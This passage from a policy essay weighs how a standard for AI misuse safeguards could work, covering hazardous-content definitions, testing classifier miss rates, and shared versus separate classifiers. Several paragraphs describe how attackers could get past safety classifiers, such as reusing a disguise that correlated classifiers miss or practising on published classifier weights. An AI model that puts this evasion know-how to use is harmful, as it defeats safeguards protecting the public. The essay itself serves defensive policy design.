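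The objection about lawful speech and research is harder to answer. A virologist whom one company blocks can now try another, but under a common definition of hazardous content, every company would impose the same block, even if the definition were too broad. In the United States, a law that told companies which answers to withhold might also face a First Amendment challenge. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would restrict its examiners to national security and exclude content moderation. That would keep them away from political speech, but it wouldn't help the virologist, because lawful research on dangerous viruses is also a matter of national security.

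A standard could protect research better by requiring developers to block only a narrow core of content, such as detailed help with producing a known weapon. Developers could still block more, at the risk of losing customers, and would have to publish their false-positive rates. Trusted access could let vetted users do some of the work that developers block outside the core. The core would need a public appeals process, because developers could no longer correct a bad definition themselves.

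Large firms may also gain an advantage, because testing costs roughly the same whatever a company's size. A $2 million programme costs 0.2 cents per user for a service with a billion users, and $20 per user for one with 100,000. Large firms can also shape the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suspects that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns.

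The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set requirements according to the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. That would spare small companies paperwork, but people seeking to misuse AI could then turn to a small company with a very capable but poorly protected model. It would be safer to base the duty to protect a model on what the model can do, and to reduce the burden on small developers by paying for their tests or giving them shared tools. Company size could still determine how much a developer has to report.

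Most of the system would not cover models with published weights, because anyone who runs one can leave out the classifier. But many people use these models through hosting companies, and a standard could apply to those companies. OpenAI wants governments to require hosting services, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls for stronger safeguards when a release is irreversible, which could mean stricter tests before a developer publishes weights. Neither measure would affect a model that is already on a misuser's own computer. If SecureBio is right that downloadable models are only about four months behind, a standard for online services would delay misusers' access to a given capability, and the delay would be longer for those with less technical skill.

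### Setting a minimum

A minimum performance standard has to limit both false positives and misses, and the harmless test set should include questions from working scientists.

The limit on misses also needs a large enough test. If a classifier misses 5% of attacks, it will stop 59 in a row with a probability of about 5%:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% needs to run 59 attacks with no misses, or 93 with at most one. The attacks must also differ from one another, because 59 versions of the same disguise would show only that the classifier recognises that disguise.

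Requiring even a well-measured percentage gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying, as Anthropic's public contest of 2025 showed. A minimum standard could instead be based on effort. For example, it could require that skilled red-teamers with a stated budget fail to find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. This matches the developers' stated aim of making such jailbreaks slow and expensive to find. But the result would depend on who the red-teamers are, so an evaluator would have to test every service using people of similar skill, with the same questions and rewards.

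A standard would need to require repeated tests of the service that customers use, including unannounced tests, because one test at launch wouldn't be enough. SecureBio found that results on its BioTIER benchmark can change from day to day because developers alter their safeguards without releasing a new model.

### One shared classifier or several

The furthest-reaching standard would have every developer run the same classifier. Suppose five developers each run their own, each classifier misses a hazardous request 5% of the time, and the misses are independent. The chance that at least one service lets the request through is:

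1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

With one shared classifier, a hazardous request has a 5% chance of getting through, and if it does, it gets through at all five services. An average of 0.25 services fail per request whether the classifiers are shared or separate. Separate classifiers spread those failures over more requests, so someone willing to try all five services succeeds more often than with a shared classifier.

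A service can also run two classifiers in series and block a request if either flags it. If each classifier misses 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). Anthropic's cascade blocks an answer only if both stages flag it. Under that rule, the same two classifiers would let through almost 10% of attacks.

| Arrangement | At least one of five services misses the request | All five miss it |
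|---|---|---|
| Each service runs one classifier of its own | 23% | Almost never |
| All services run one shared classifier | 5% | 5% |
| Each service runs two classifiers of its own | 1.2% | Almost never |
| Each service runs the shared classifier and one of its own | 1.1% | Almost never |

Combining one shared classifier with each company's own works about as well as running two separate classifiers at every service, and the five companies together have to build six classifiers instead of ten. It also avoids the main danger of relying on a shared classifier alone, because an attack that defeats the shared one still has to get past each company's own. However, two classifiers produce more false positives than one. If each wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the two together could flag up to 0.1%.

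All these figures depend on independence. If each classifier misses a share *p* of requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that two classifiers with 5% miss rates both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5% |

Nobody appears to have published this correlation for classifiers from different developers, so the benefit of combining them is unknown. It is very unlikely to be as large as it would be if the classifiers failed independently. In Gleave's experience, different layers catch many of the same attacks. Anthropic found that its probe and its text classifier tend to fail on different attacks, but that shows only that they overlap less than two text classifiers do. In Anthropic's first prototype, the output classifier missed about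 a quarter of the attacks that had already got past the input classifier and the model's refusals. If it would have missed far fewer than a quarter of all attacks by itself, the layers share weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell unless Anthropic publishes that figure.

Classifiers can share weaknesses even when their developers don't copy one another. Suppose 4% of hazardous requests use a disguise that each classifier misses 80% of the time, and each misses just under 2% of the rest. Each classifier then misses 5% of requests overall. Any two of them both miss 2.6% of requests, ten times the figure for independent classifiers, and nearly all of those requests use the disguise. Because the classifiers fail together more often, the chance that at least one of five services fails is about 13%, compared with 23% if they were independent. Correlation therefore reduces the benefit of trying several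 services, and also makes a second classifier less useful.

Real attackers make the shared weakness worse because they don't send requests at random. Once they discover the disguise, they will use it every time. With a shared classifier, they could practise on whichever company monitors its accounts least, then use what works on the other four. If the standards body published the classifier's weights, attackers could practise on their own computers without anyone noticing. Hosting the classifier centrally would prevent that, but companies would have to send their customers' conversations to an outside organisation. The one advantage of a shared classifier here is that a single repair would protect every service at once.

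As a compromise, developers could train different models on a shared pool of confirmed misses and harmless look-alikes. This would help small companies without giving attackers a single target. The classifiers would still become more alike, since a hazard missing from the pool would be missing from every company's training. The pool would also contain dangerous answers and working jailbreaks, so it would need the same protection as a jailbreak clearinghouse. Developers could publish the harmless examples first, since they carry little risk.

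Probes can't be shared this way because each works only with the model it was trained on. Requiring everyone to rely on one text classifier could therefore discourage the use of probes, the safeguard whose mistakes seem to differ most from a text classifier's. A shared classifier makes more sense as a layer that small developers and hosting companies can add. To measure how much protection it adds, evaluators could run the same attacks against each company's classifier separately and publish how often two or more classifiers miss the same attack.
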